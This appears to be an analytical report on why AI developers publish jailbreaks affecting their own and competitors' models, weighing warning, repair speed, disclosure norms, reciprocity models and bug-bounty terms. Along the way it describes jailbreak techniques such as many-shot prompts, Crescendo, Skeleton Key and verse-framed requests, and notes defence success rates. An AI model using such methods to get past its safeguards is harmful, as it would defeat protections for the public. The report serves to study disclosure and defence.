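# Why AI developers publish jailbreaks of their own and competitors' models

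## What developers publish about jailbreaks, and how a motive can be inferred

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Since 2024, some companies that build and sell AI models have published jailbreaks, including ones that work on both their own models and their competitors'. The best-known cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft, which sells access to many companies' models through its Azure cloud service. The companies present these reports as warnings that help everyone fix a shared flaw. Observers have proposed less selfless motives: setting the rules for disclosure, selling security products, attracting researchers, influencing governments, or looking responsible.

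### Safeguards and the ways around them

Large language models learn patterns from huge quantities of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. In its raw form, such a model can be coaxed into explaining how to buy an illegal firearm, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Star in 2026. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The basic safeguard is further training, in which the developer shows the model thousands of requests it should refuse and the model learns to refuse similar ones.

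Training of this kind works only part of the time, so developers restrict who can use the model, monitor what users do and ban accounts. They also run safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, one such system cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Business Standard's *Explained*. Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

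A jailbreak defeats one or more of these layers. It differs from an ordinary computer break-in because the attacker already has legitimate access to the model and gains no access to anyone else's data. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* (2024) describes the effect as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. The harm depends on what the model was otherwise unwilling to do. A jailbreak may only make a chatbot talk like a pirate, as Microsoft noted in *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* (2024), or it may extract detailed instructions for a crime.

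Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Many unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, works across a wide range of harmful requests, but standards differ on how wide that range must be. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a common rating scheme for cyber jailbreaks in November 2026 and invited comments until 21 December. Its top score for breadth requires success in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reported. A developer's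 claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in its model could therefore be true by one of these standards and false by the other.

### Why one jailbreak often works on several companies' models

The leading developers all build safeguards with the same basic techniques, so their safeguards tend to share the same weaknesses. In *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, reported that almost exactly the same wording got past the safeguards of several companies' services, and concluded that the weakness was systemic. Researchers in Italy later got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into verse, The Star reported. The idea goes back at least to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which the software developer Simon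 Willison recalled in June 2026.

Some jailbreaks transfer between models because they exploit an ability that models need to be useful. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) linked the jailbreak it describes to models' ordinary ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which no developer wants to remove.

Jailbreaks don't always transfer between models, though. In 2026, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidently, companies that share training methods can still add very different defences. The zeros don't prove that the last two models have no universal jailbreaks, because FAR.AI built its attacks only from publicly known techniques. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026),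 Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

A developer's motive for publishing a jailbreak is harder to judge when the jailbreak works across the industry, because publishing it reveals a weakness in both the developer's own models and its competitors'.

### What counts as a developer jailbreak publication

In this report, a developer is a company that trains AI models or sells access to them. A developer jailbreak publication is a developer's public report on a jailbreak that works on its own models, competitors' models or both. Every model that Microsoft listed as vulnerable to the Skeleton Key jailbreak came from another company, but Microsoft still counts as a developer because it hosts other companies' models for its customers and had to protect its own Copilot assistants against the same jailbreak.

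Reports by outside researchers, such as the Italian group or FAR.AI, differ from these publications, though readers often group them together. Outside researchers have their own interests (FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release), but they have no model to defend. They can also compare companies with one another, which the companies seldom do themselves. FAR.AI complained in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that, until recently, developers described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor.

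Security vendors that train no models of their own also report weaknesses in other companies' models. LayerX, a cybersecurity firm, found in 2026 that a few plain sentences could get Claude to attack a computer network, and told Anthropic. Gray Swan, a startup that helps companies secure AI systems, launched a public tracker of model weaknesses in December 2026 (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but a firm that sells protection has a commercial reason to show that models need it. A developer has that reason only if it also sells protection.

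Private reports to a company or a government are not publications. Many arrive through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, often under a non-disclosure agreement. Others arrive by other means. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers on a way past the model's safeguards. That report was private, but Anthropic's public account of the same jailbreak is a developer jailbreak publication.

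Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies privately and publishes after giving them time to respond. CERT/CC has coordinated such disclosures for software since 1988. Anthropic and Microsoft both informed other developers before publishing their 2024 jailbreaks. Under a bug bounty with a permanent non-disclosure agreement, the finder reports the flaw privately but cannot publish it.

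### The main cases

The 2024 reports each announced a new technique, while those of August 2025 came from an exchange in which Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and released the results on the same day. OpenAI (2025) published one half of the results, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) published the other in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The tests covered jailbreaks and misuse, among other things. Crouse (2025) listed models from each company in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. VentureBeat reported that models that reason at length before answering resisted jailbreaks well, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

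Anthropic wrote twice about the Fable 5 jailbreak in 2026. It first published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It then released a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which Mitchell (2026) covered on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The table omits the draft because Anthropic announced no new jailbreak in it.

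| Publisher | Date | Models affected or tested | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (many-shot jailbreaking) | 2 April 2024 | Anthropic's own and other developers' | Anthropic's website; conference paper |
| Microsoft (Crescendo) | April 2024 | The best-known models of the time | Microsoft Security blog; research paper |
| Microsoft (Skeleton Key) | June 2024 | Models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI | Microsoft Security blog |
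| OpenAI (joint exercise) | 27 August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's website |
| Bowman and colleagues, for Anthropic (joint exercise) | 27 August 2025 | OpenAI's models, among them GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog |
| Anthropic (statement on Fable 5) | 12 June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's website |
| Anthropic (account of the Fable 5 jailbreak) | 30 June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's website |

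### Why motive is hard to read

Anthropic and Microsoft may each have had more than one reason to publish jailbreaks, because a company's researchers, security staff, marketers and lawyers want different things.

Researchers may want the flaw repaired, and they also want credit for finding it. Security staff want other firms to fix the same flaw, and marketers want customers to trust the brand. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One of its many co-authors, Rylan Schaeffer, writes on his page about the paper that he ran tests on freely available models and helped answer the reviewers. His reasons for joining the project may have differed from those that persuaded Anthropic's management to put the result on the company's website.

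Developers may have legal and reputational reasons to stay silent about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They add that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. These incentives are plausible, but there is less evidence that they explain what companies actually do. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automated reply, which could be explained by fear of lawsuits or by a lack of staff to answer email.

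A single report can serve many interests within a company. In its Crescendo post, Microsoft announced a research finding, said it had alerted other vendors, offered security teams a testing tool and named an Azure product as an example of the defence. Readers can't tell from the text alone which of these purposes got the post approved. Stated reasons don't help much either. Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing its many-shot work, all about repair and preparation, but a company that cared only about its image would have given much the same ones.

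### Two readings and a test

One interpretation is that a developer publishes a jailbreak as a warning, because it has found a flaw that other developers share and wants them to fix it, with any good publicity being a by-product.

The competing explanation is safety-washing, or presenting a company as safer or more responsible than its conduct warrants. On this view, the developer publishes because admitting a carefully chosen flaw improves its image, and any help to other companies is a by-product.

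Both readings can be partly true of the same report. Engineers may have written it to warn their peers, and executives may have approved it because it made the company look good. One then has to ask which motive was decisive.

A carmaker that recalls a model because its brakes can fail protects drivers, but it also satisfies the regulator, heads off lawsuits and can advertise its concern for safety. All of these motives are probably present, so listing them does little to explain the recall. If the company had known about the brakes for a year and announced the recall a week after the regulator opened an inquiry, fear of the regulator would seem decisive, even if the engineers sincerely worried about drivers. If it had recalled the cars at once, in a country with no recall law, concern for drivers would be much harder to dismiss as a motive.

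A motive is decisive, then, if without it the company would not have published, or would have published something different. A developer might publish out of real concern but let its marketing department choose the timing, the title and the competitors to name. Marketing would then be a decisive motive as well as concern, because it shaped the report.

The test does not always identify a single motive. If a report needed approval from both the research team and the sales team, both teams' motives were decisive. If either team would have gotten it published alone, neither motive was decisive, and there is no good answer to why the company "really" published it.

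Nobody can rerun history with one motive removed, so applying the test means comparing cases where a motive was strong with cases where it was weak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare Anthropic's channels for receiving jailbreak reports in this way. The company runs a closed programme with a strict non-disclosure agreement for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, it opened a channel that anyone may use without such an agreement, shortly after the US government had intervened over that risk. They infer that outside pressure, not the severity of the danger, explains the difference. The timing supports this inference, but the two channels also deal with different material, and a company might reasonably guard a method for extracting weapons recipes more closely than a method for finding software bugs that other models can find too. Two channels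 that handled equally dangerous material under unequal pressure would make a better comparison.

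## The case that publication warns others and speeds up repair

In April 2024, Anthropic published a post on many-shot jailbreaking, a technique that fills a very long prompt with invented exchanges in which an AI assistant goes along with harmful requests, until the model follows the pattern. The technique worked on models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The post gave four reasons for publishing, under the heading "Why we're publishing this research". Even if something else motivated Anthropic, these reasons make a serious argument that a developer who finds a shared flaw should tell everybody about it.

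### Anthropic's four reasons

The most obvious reason to publish a jailbreak is to get it fixed sooner. Anthropic had found the flaw hard to fix and hoped that other researchers would help find a solution. This assumes that a solution exists, and that someone who had not already heard about the flaw privately might find it. In the full paper, Anthropic's researchers conceded that a complete fix might be impossible, in which case they hoped their findings would influence public policy instead.

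Anthropic also wanted to encourage a culture in which developers and researchers openly share such exploits. A company that goes first risks that its competitors will read its disclosures and keep quiet about their own flaws, so the argument assumes that enough of them will follow. It is a weak argument for telling the general public, because developers and researchers can share exploits in confidence, as Anthropic had already done with this one.

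Anthropic also thought that others would soon find the flaw independently, if they hadn't already. The attack was simple, and models' new ability to handle long prompts was attracting a lot of attention. Two papers from 2023 had studied a shorter version of the attack, and two other groups had published work in which they gave models very large numbers of examples of ordinary, harmless tasks. Somebody would probably have put these ideas together. For the argument to hold, though, some of the people who did so would also have to want to misuse the result, and they would have to get there before developers fixed the flaw.

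The last reason is timing. Anthropic did not think the models of 2024 posed catastrophic risks, but it thought future models might, so it wanted developers to work on jailbreaks while mistakes would still do less harm. One reason for its concern was that it had found the attack often worked better on larger models. The argument holds only if defences developed on weak models still work on strong ones and developers use the time.

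### What Anthropic did before publishing

Anthropic briefed competing developers and some academics in confidence before the post appeared, and it added some protections to its own models. At one briefing, a meeting with many language model providers, Anthropic's researchers presented both the attack and the defences they had tried. Anthropic did not state in its post how long the other companies had to respond.

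One of those defences was to train the model further to refuse such attacks. Anthropic said this "merely delayed the jailbreak". The training made the model more resistant when the prompt contained no examples of bad behaviour, but it barely changed how quickly that resistance fell as examples were added, so a long enough prompt still got through. The researchers had trained the model only on attacks with up to ten examples, and they left open the possibility that a different kind of training would do better.

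Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked much better. In one test, on requests involving deception, Anthropic placed warnings before and after the user's text, which cut the attack's success rate from 61 per cent to 2 per cent. Adding examples of refusals instead reduced it only to 54 per cent. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary work, so the 2 per cent figure is a promising laboratory result but not yet a finished repair.

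Anthropic could therefore offer a partial remedy along with the warning, which strengthens its case for publishing because readers who wanted to protect a model had somewhere to start.

### A simple model of the choice

Let T be the number of months for which a flaw stays usable, and let q be the chance that attackers find it unaided. If a developer publishes, attackers certainly know about the flaw, and they can use it until somebody fixes it, which takes T(published) months. If the developer stays silent, the repair takes longer, but attackers may never find the flaw at all, so their expected time with it is q times T(silent). Publication does less harm when

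T(published) < q × T(silent).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers repair a published flaw in 4 months and an unpublished one in 12. Attackers can use the published flaw for all 4 months. If they have a 60 per cent chance of finding the unpublished flaw unaided, they can use it for an expected 7.2 months, so publication reduces exposure. Publication increases exposure if that chance is below one in three. At 20 per cent, for example, the expected exposure without publication is 2.4 months.

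The inequality also shows that Anthropic's reasons depend on one another. Faster repair makes the left side smaller, and a higher chance that attackers will find the flaw themselves makes the right side larger, but neither is enough alone. If publication doesn't speed up repair, T is the same on both sides and the inequality cannot hold, however likely attackers are to find the flaw. Nor is any repair fast enough to justify publishing a flaw that attackers would never have found.

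The model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions favor publication. It assumes that attackers who find a flaw do so on the first day. If they find it halfway through the 12 months on average, silence leads to only 3.6 expected months of misuse at q = 0.6, less than the 4 months under publication. The model also leaves out the number of attackers. A discovery may stay with one group, while anyone can read a published report. If publication doubles the misuse in each month, its 4 months count as 8, more than the original 7.2 for silence.

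Publication can also help attackers improve on the original attack. In 2025 *PANDAS*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, presented a stronger version of many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers could hardly have built on the basic attack if nobody had published it, though they might still have developed their version if somebody else had.

Businesses that learn of a flaw from a published jailbreak can take precautions before anyone repairs it, for example by keeping the vulnerable model away from sensitive tasks. Researchers may also learn something from one jailbreak that helps them defend against others.

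How much they learn is disputed. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares jailbreak defence to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train their models against known attacks and attackers then find new ones. It quotes the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said that the wider field of attacks on machine learning "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". If that is right, repairing one flaw mostly sends attackers on to the next, and publication saves fewer months than the model suggests. But the comparison also supports sharing, because developers can only train against attacks they know about.

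### Whether private notice would be enough

The model compares publication with silence, but Anthropic had already briefed other developers. The fair comparison is therefore between publishing after briefing them and briefing them alone.

This makes publication much harder to justify, because publication generally adds less when a private briefing works well. Suppose the briefing alone would have led to a repair in 5 months instead of 12, and publication shortened this to 4. Publication would then be the better choice only if attackers had more than an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw unaided.

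The objection is that private briefings already reach everyone who can fix the flaw. Only a few companies train the leading models, and only they can retrain them. There is also evidence that private reporting leads to repairs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described how his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found and reported attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, then worked with the companies to fix them.

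The usual reply is that many people who could act on the warning never get a briefing, including small developers, companies that build products on other firms' models, and academics outside the circle that Anthropic contacted. A company that builds on someone else's model can't retrain it, but it can often filter the prompts that pass through its product or add a warning to them, and a defence of this kind did best in Anthropic's tests.

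The reply is especially strong for models that anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama. The original developer cannot remotely repair copies that people have made, and no briefing list could include everyone who has one. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested defences on the smallest Llama 3.1 model using single rented graphics processors. Work on that scale is feasible for people whom no AI company would think to invite to a confidential meeting.

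The reply is weaker for closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Customers can add some protections themselves, but they depend on the developer for most of the repair, and the developer has already been briefed. A small firm may also lack the staff to act on a warning.

Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that these people should learn that a flaw exists and how to defend against it, not that they need the full method. Anthropic published the full technical details of many-shot jailbreaking, which a critic could fairly call more than the warning required. The extra detail probably made little difference, because the attack is simple enough that a competent attacker could reconstruct it from a one-sentence description. Withholding the details would give defenders much more time if the jailbreak had taken months of specialist work to find.

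### Whether anyone acted on the warning

The best evidence that another developer acted comes from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published less than four months after Anthropic's post, cites Anthropic's paper and warns that models with long context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) are vulnerable to the attack unless developers take specific measures. Meta trained its models on examples in which safe behaviour followed demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. It reported that this effectively neutralised even attacks with 256 demonstrations, the most in Anthropic's post, while hardly increasing refusals of harmless requests. Meta also built a test from Anthropic's method and ran it on the finished model.

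This is what a successful warning should look like, but it does not show that the public post was necessary. Anthropic had tested one of Meta's earlier models and briefed many providers, so Meta may well have heard about the flaw privately first. The citation proves that Meta read the paper, but Meta might have done the same work after a confidential meeting.

Meta's claim of success also calls for some caution. It rests on internal tests that focus on the largest model in the family and that, as Meta acknowledged, outsiders cannot reproduce. Ackerman and Panickssery attacked the smallest model with 48 examples and found it highly susceptible, so Meta evidently did not solve the problem for the whole family.

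Ackerman and Panickssery then built their own defence. They trained the model on about 4,000 examples, some of them ordinary conversations and others attacks that ended in a proper response, and tested this together with a filter that strips certain formatting from the user's text. When the attack used 48 examples, training alone made it fail almost completely, and the model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than before. The training also made resistance fall more slowly as examples were added to the attack, which Anthropic's had not done. On one set of harmful questions, however, they projected that the attack would still succeed against the trained model at around 256 examples, about four times as much text as the model could accept in their set-up.

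The paper is good evidence that a published attack lets others look for repairs, but it is not independent, because Nina Panickssery was also an author of Anthropic's original paper and would have known about the attack without the post.

The publication was useful to others even when they didn't use it to repair a model. Zaremba and colleagues used the attack to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, models that reason before they answer. In many of the tests, the attacker tried to make the model get a sum wrong, and the attack tended to fail more often when the model spent longer reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cited Anthropic's early evidence that larger models are more vulnerable and called it "particularly concerning".

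There is also evidence that developers can leave a published flaw unrepaired. Davies reported that his team needed about 10 minutes to break one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. He attributed the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences and in small part to greater model intelligence, but said his team had still broken every model it had tried. The investment was also uneven, as one model took about five hours to break on requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

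The wide gap FAR.AI found between four companies' models in 2026 is consistent with this, since all four could read about the techniques behind its attacks. Publication seems to make repair possible for everyone, but how soon repair happens depends on what each company is willing to spend. In the simple model, T(published) may be 4 months at one company and well over a year at another.

### Whether the argument from timing still holds

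In 2024 Anthropic's researchers made a provisional case for disclosing new jailbreaks, writing that the benefits "currently outweigh" the risk that people will adopt them widely. They added that organisations were making little use of the models in high-stakes fields such as defence and healthcare, but that this was likely to change quickly.

The case that publication warns others and speeds up repair is much harder to make in 2026, when a report of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5.

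If models become more dangerous and each month of misuse does ten times as much damage, both sides of the inequality grow tenfold and the answer stays the same. The answer can change if the harm is a single catastrophe rather than damage that adds up each month. Suppose attackers who know about a jailbreak have a 5 per cent chance each month of causing a catastrophe with it. Using the earlier figures of 4 months, 12 months and q = 0.6, the risk is about 19 per cent with publication and about 28 per cent with silence, so publication is still better. If the monthly chance is 50 per cent, the risk is about 94 per cent with publication and about 60 per cent with silence. When attackers need only a few weeks to cause a catastrophe, even a quick repair comes too late, and the best protection is the chance that they never find the flaw.

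These numbers are also invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Still, the reasoning that supported openness about many-shot jailbreaking in 2024 may support withholding the details of a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons in 2026. It would not support withholding everything, because a developer can announce that the flaw exists, say which models it affects and describe the defence, while giving the method only to people who need it for repairs.

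Developers' conduct in 2025 and 2026 roughly fits this division. Zaremba and colleagues openly described new attacks on OpenAI's own reasoning models in January 2025, but they worked mainly with artificial tasks, where a successful attack does no damage. Private channels are common for more dangerous material. Davies's team took its findings to the companies, and Anthropic runs a closed programme for weapons-related jailbreaks. Such secrecy keeps dangerous methods from spreading but also spares the company embarrassment, so the practice alone can't show which matters more to the company.

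## The case that publication sets rules for disclosure

Anthropic and Microsoft told competing developers about their 2024 jailbreaks before the public. On one account of their motives, this order mattered as much as the jailbreaks, because a developer that notifies competitors and waits before publishing shows how it wants them to behave when they find a flaw in its own models. Microsoft came close to saying so in its Crescendo post, where it asked anyone who finds a flaw in any AI platform to follow responsible disclosure practices with the platform's owner.

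This account doesn't require any altruism. A developer that gives a warning this year gains if it receives one next year.

### How reciprocity would work

Suppose company A finds a jailbreak that works on its own models and on company B's. It tells B privately, and B protects its models before attackers learn of the flaw. A spends some staff time on the warning, gives up a possible advantage over B, and reveals a weakness in its own models. A year later, B finds a jailbreak that works on A's models and warns A. If a warning helps the company that receives it more than it hurts the company that sends it, both are better off.

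B could do better still by accepting A's warning and sending nothing back. If the two companies expected to deal with each other only once, neither would have a selfish reason to share. B has such a reason only if free-riding now would mean losing later warnings.

Let b be the value of receiving a warning, c the cost of sending one, and d the chance that the arrangement lasts another year. If each company finds one flaw a year, a company that always shares can expect to gain (b − c)/(1 − d) in total. A company that keeps quiet gains b in the first year and nothing afterwards, provided that the others notice and cut it off. Sharing is the better policy when

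c < d × b.

If d is 0.9, sharing pays whenever sending a warning costs less than nine-tenths of what receiving one is worth.

The weak point is the assumption that the others notice. A company that sends no warnings may be hiding its discoveries, or it may not have made any. If the others detect a free-rider with probability p each year, the condition becomes

c < b × dp / (1 − d + dp).

With d still at 0.9 but only a 10 per cent chance of detection each year, sharing is worthwhile only if its downside is less than about 47 per cent of b. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company that wants reciprocity would also want sharing to be visible.

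Publication makes some of the disclosure between developers visible. Anthropic's announcement that it briefed its competitors lets customers and governments ask those companies what they have shared in return. Customers and governments still can't see what a company has found and kept to itself.

Publishing a report also warns companies that never share anything, whereas a developer can limit private warnings to companies that reciprocate. Reciprocity is therefore a better explanation for notifying competitors than for publishing afterwards. To explain publication too, one has to suppose that the developer wants to advertise the rule to companies and researchers who don't yet follow it.

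Companies can also publish at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI released the results of their 2025 exchange together, so neither had to go first and hope the other would follow.

### The model from software security

AI developers borrowed the sequence of notice, delay and publication from software security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe coordinated disclosure in software as a compromise that researchers and software companies reached after a long struggle. The finder usually waits a few months before publishing, and CERT/CC publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. This gives the company time to fix the flaw but doesn't let it suppress the finding indefinitely.

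Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers set up in 2014, is the closest precedent for a company publishing flaws in its competitors' products. The team gives the maker of a flawed product 90 days to fix it, then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists. In January 2015, it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained publicly, and the following month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies about to release a fix.

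Google set a deadline for disclosure and amended the rule after a competitor objected. The deadline has since spread well beyond Google. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* calls 90 days the industry standard and adopts it as a target for flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. Anthropic's public dashboard, updated in November 2026, still described the same practice of giving private notice and then allowing time for a repair (Anthropic, 2026).

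This is good evidence that a company can establish a disclosure norm by example. But Project Zero had a fixed deadline, which Google said it also applied to its own products. Competitors therefore knew what to expect, and outsiders could check whether Google treated everyone alike. The jailbreak publications of 2024 had no comparable rule. Microsoft wrote that it had "quickly" shared its Crescendo findings with other vendors, but it specified no waiting period, and neither did Anthropic for many-shot jailbreaking. A competitor following these examples would have learned to give notice before publishing, but not how long to wait or what to do if the developer didn't fix the problem.

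Publishing the details of an ordinary software flaw does limited harm after the company has patched it, because the flaw is usually gone once users install the update. A jailbreak often has no clean patch, so publishing it can still help attackers. In one test, Anthropic's best defence against many-shot jailbreaking still let 2 per cent of attempts succeed. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher score when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

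An AI developer may therefore miss a 90-day deadline for fixing a jailbreak while working hard on a problem that nobody has solved, whereas a software company that misses one has probably been slow. Publication could then expose every leading model at once, including the publisher's own, which gives the publisher a reason for caution that Google did not have when it published a flaw in Windows.

Jailbreaks are easier to deal with than software flaws in one respect. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can add a new filter for all its customers at once, without waiting for them to install an update.

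### What the companies promised

The White House had asked for this kind of sharing before any of the 2024 publications. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. TAG Alliances' *White House Announces Voluntary Commitments from AI Companies* summarises one as a promise to share information on managing AI risks with industry, governments, civil society and academia. Its example, "information on attempts to circumvent safeguards", closely describes a jailbreak report.

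In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies also committed to encouraging third parties to find and report vulnerabilities. This included setting up bug bounties "for responsible disclosure of weaknesses", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

Microsoft's Crescendo post appears to allude to these commitments, though it never mentions the White House. It opens with an "ongoing commitment to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which echoes the title of *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), the post in which Microsoft endorsed all the White House commitments. It also says that Microsoft prioritises research on societal risks, and Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) describes one of the White House commitments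 in nearly the same words. The Crescendo post then refers to a commitment to "share information on novel, potential threats". That sentence is not specifically about jailbreaks, since Microsoft's example of keeping the commitment was its policy on state-backed hackers.

If the allusion is real, Microsoft had another reason to publicise Crescendo, because doing so showed that it was keeping a promise. But the promise did not require publication, since a company could share information on attempts to get past safeguards in a private meeting, as Microsoft did with other vendors.

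The companies were slower to keep the promise about outsiders. More than a year after the commitments, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' output. Anthropic was just starting to test one. Anthropic linked the programme to the White House commitments in a message in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

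Sharing among the companies became more formal through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Microsoft said the launch advanced its White House commitment on information sharing. In March 2025, all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about threats to advanced AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks as an example of "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws". The agreement also covers threats from people who try to gain access to models or manipulate them, and the models' dangerous capabilities.

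The Frontier Model Forum had already tried the practice with jailbreaks, helping to notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several. This informal courtesy later became a signed agreement, which fits the idea that the early publications set a rule. But the Forum had been mandated to build channels for sharing since its launch in July 2023, before Anthropic or Microsoft published the 2024 jailbreaks, so the companies might well have reached the same agreement without those publications.

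The agreement deals with free-riding in a way that publication can't, because only members receive the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes such sharing as reciprocal and "heavily trust-dependent", and warns that it loses value if companies fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or competitive disadvantage. To reduce those fears, the agreement allows recipients to use what they learn only for purposes such as improving safeguards, testing models and doing safety research. A member may not, for example, use a competitor's jailbreak in advertising.

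It is hard to tell how much the members share. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from about a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum reports that members have exchanged "jailbreak repositories" among other things, and that this has supported their efforts to make models safer. The Forum doesn't give the number of reports or name any fix that resulted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish figures on how much members use the channel. Without those figures, readers can't rule out that a few companies supply most of the information and the others mainly receive it.

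In May 2026 the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks of the four models that FAR.AI tested. The Forum plans to include other developers of advanced AI. Until it does, a public report is one of the few ways for its members to warn all of those developers.

### One rule for insiders and another for outsiders

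A company that wanted to spread coordinated disclosure would presumably practise it with the outsiders who report jailbreaks to it. But for the most dangerous jailbreaks, Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of those their own staff find, while their bug bounties require outsiders to keep quiet about theirs.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets Claude to give detailed answers to harmful questions about biology. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. The same terms allow Anthropic to publish whatever participants submit for its safety research and related purposes, so the company could publish a jailbreak that its finder is not allowed to disclose.

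OpenAI's terms are at least as strict. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but kept the agreement.

Anthropic treats ordinary security flaws very differently from jailbreaks. In the rules for its public bug bounty, it says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose the vulnerabilities they find, and asks them only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. These are the norms of coordinated disclosure, but the bounty covers only infrastructure and code and explicitly excludes jailbreaks.

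The lack of such a promise for jailbreaks matters because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the non-disclosure agreements do not clearly allow a finder to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also affects its models. Someone who reports such a jailbreak to Anthropic may have to rely on Anthropic to warn OpenAI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers publish to encourage companies to warn one another.

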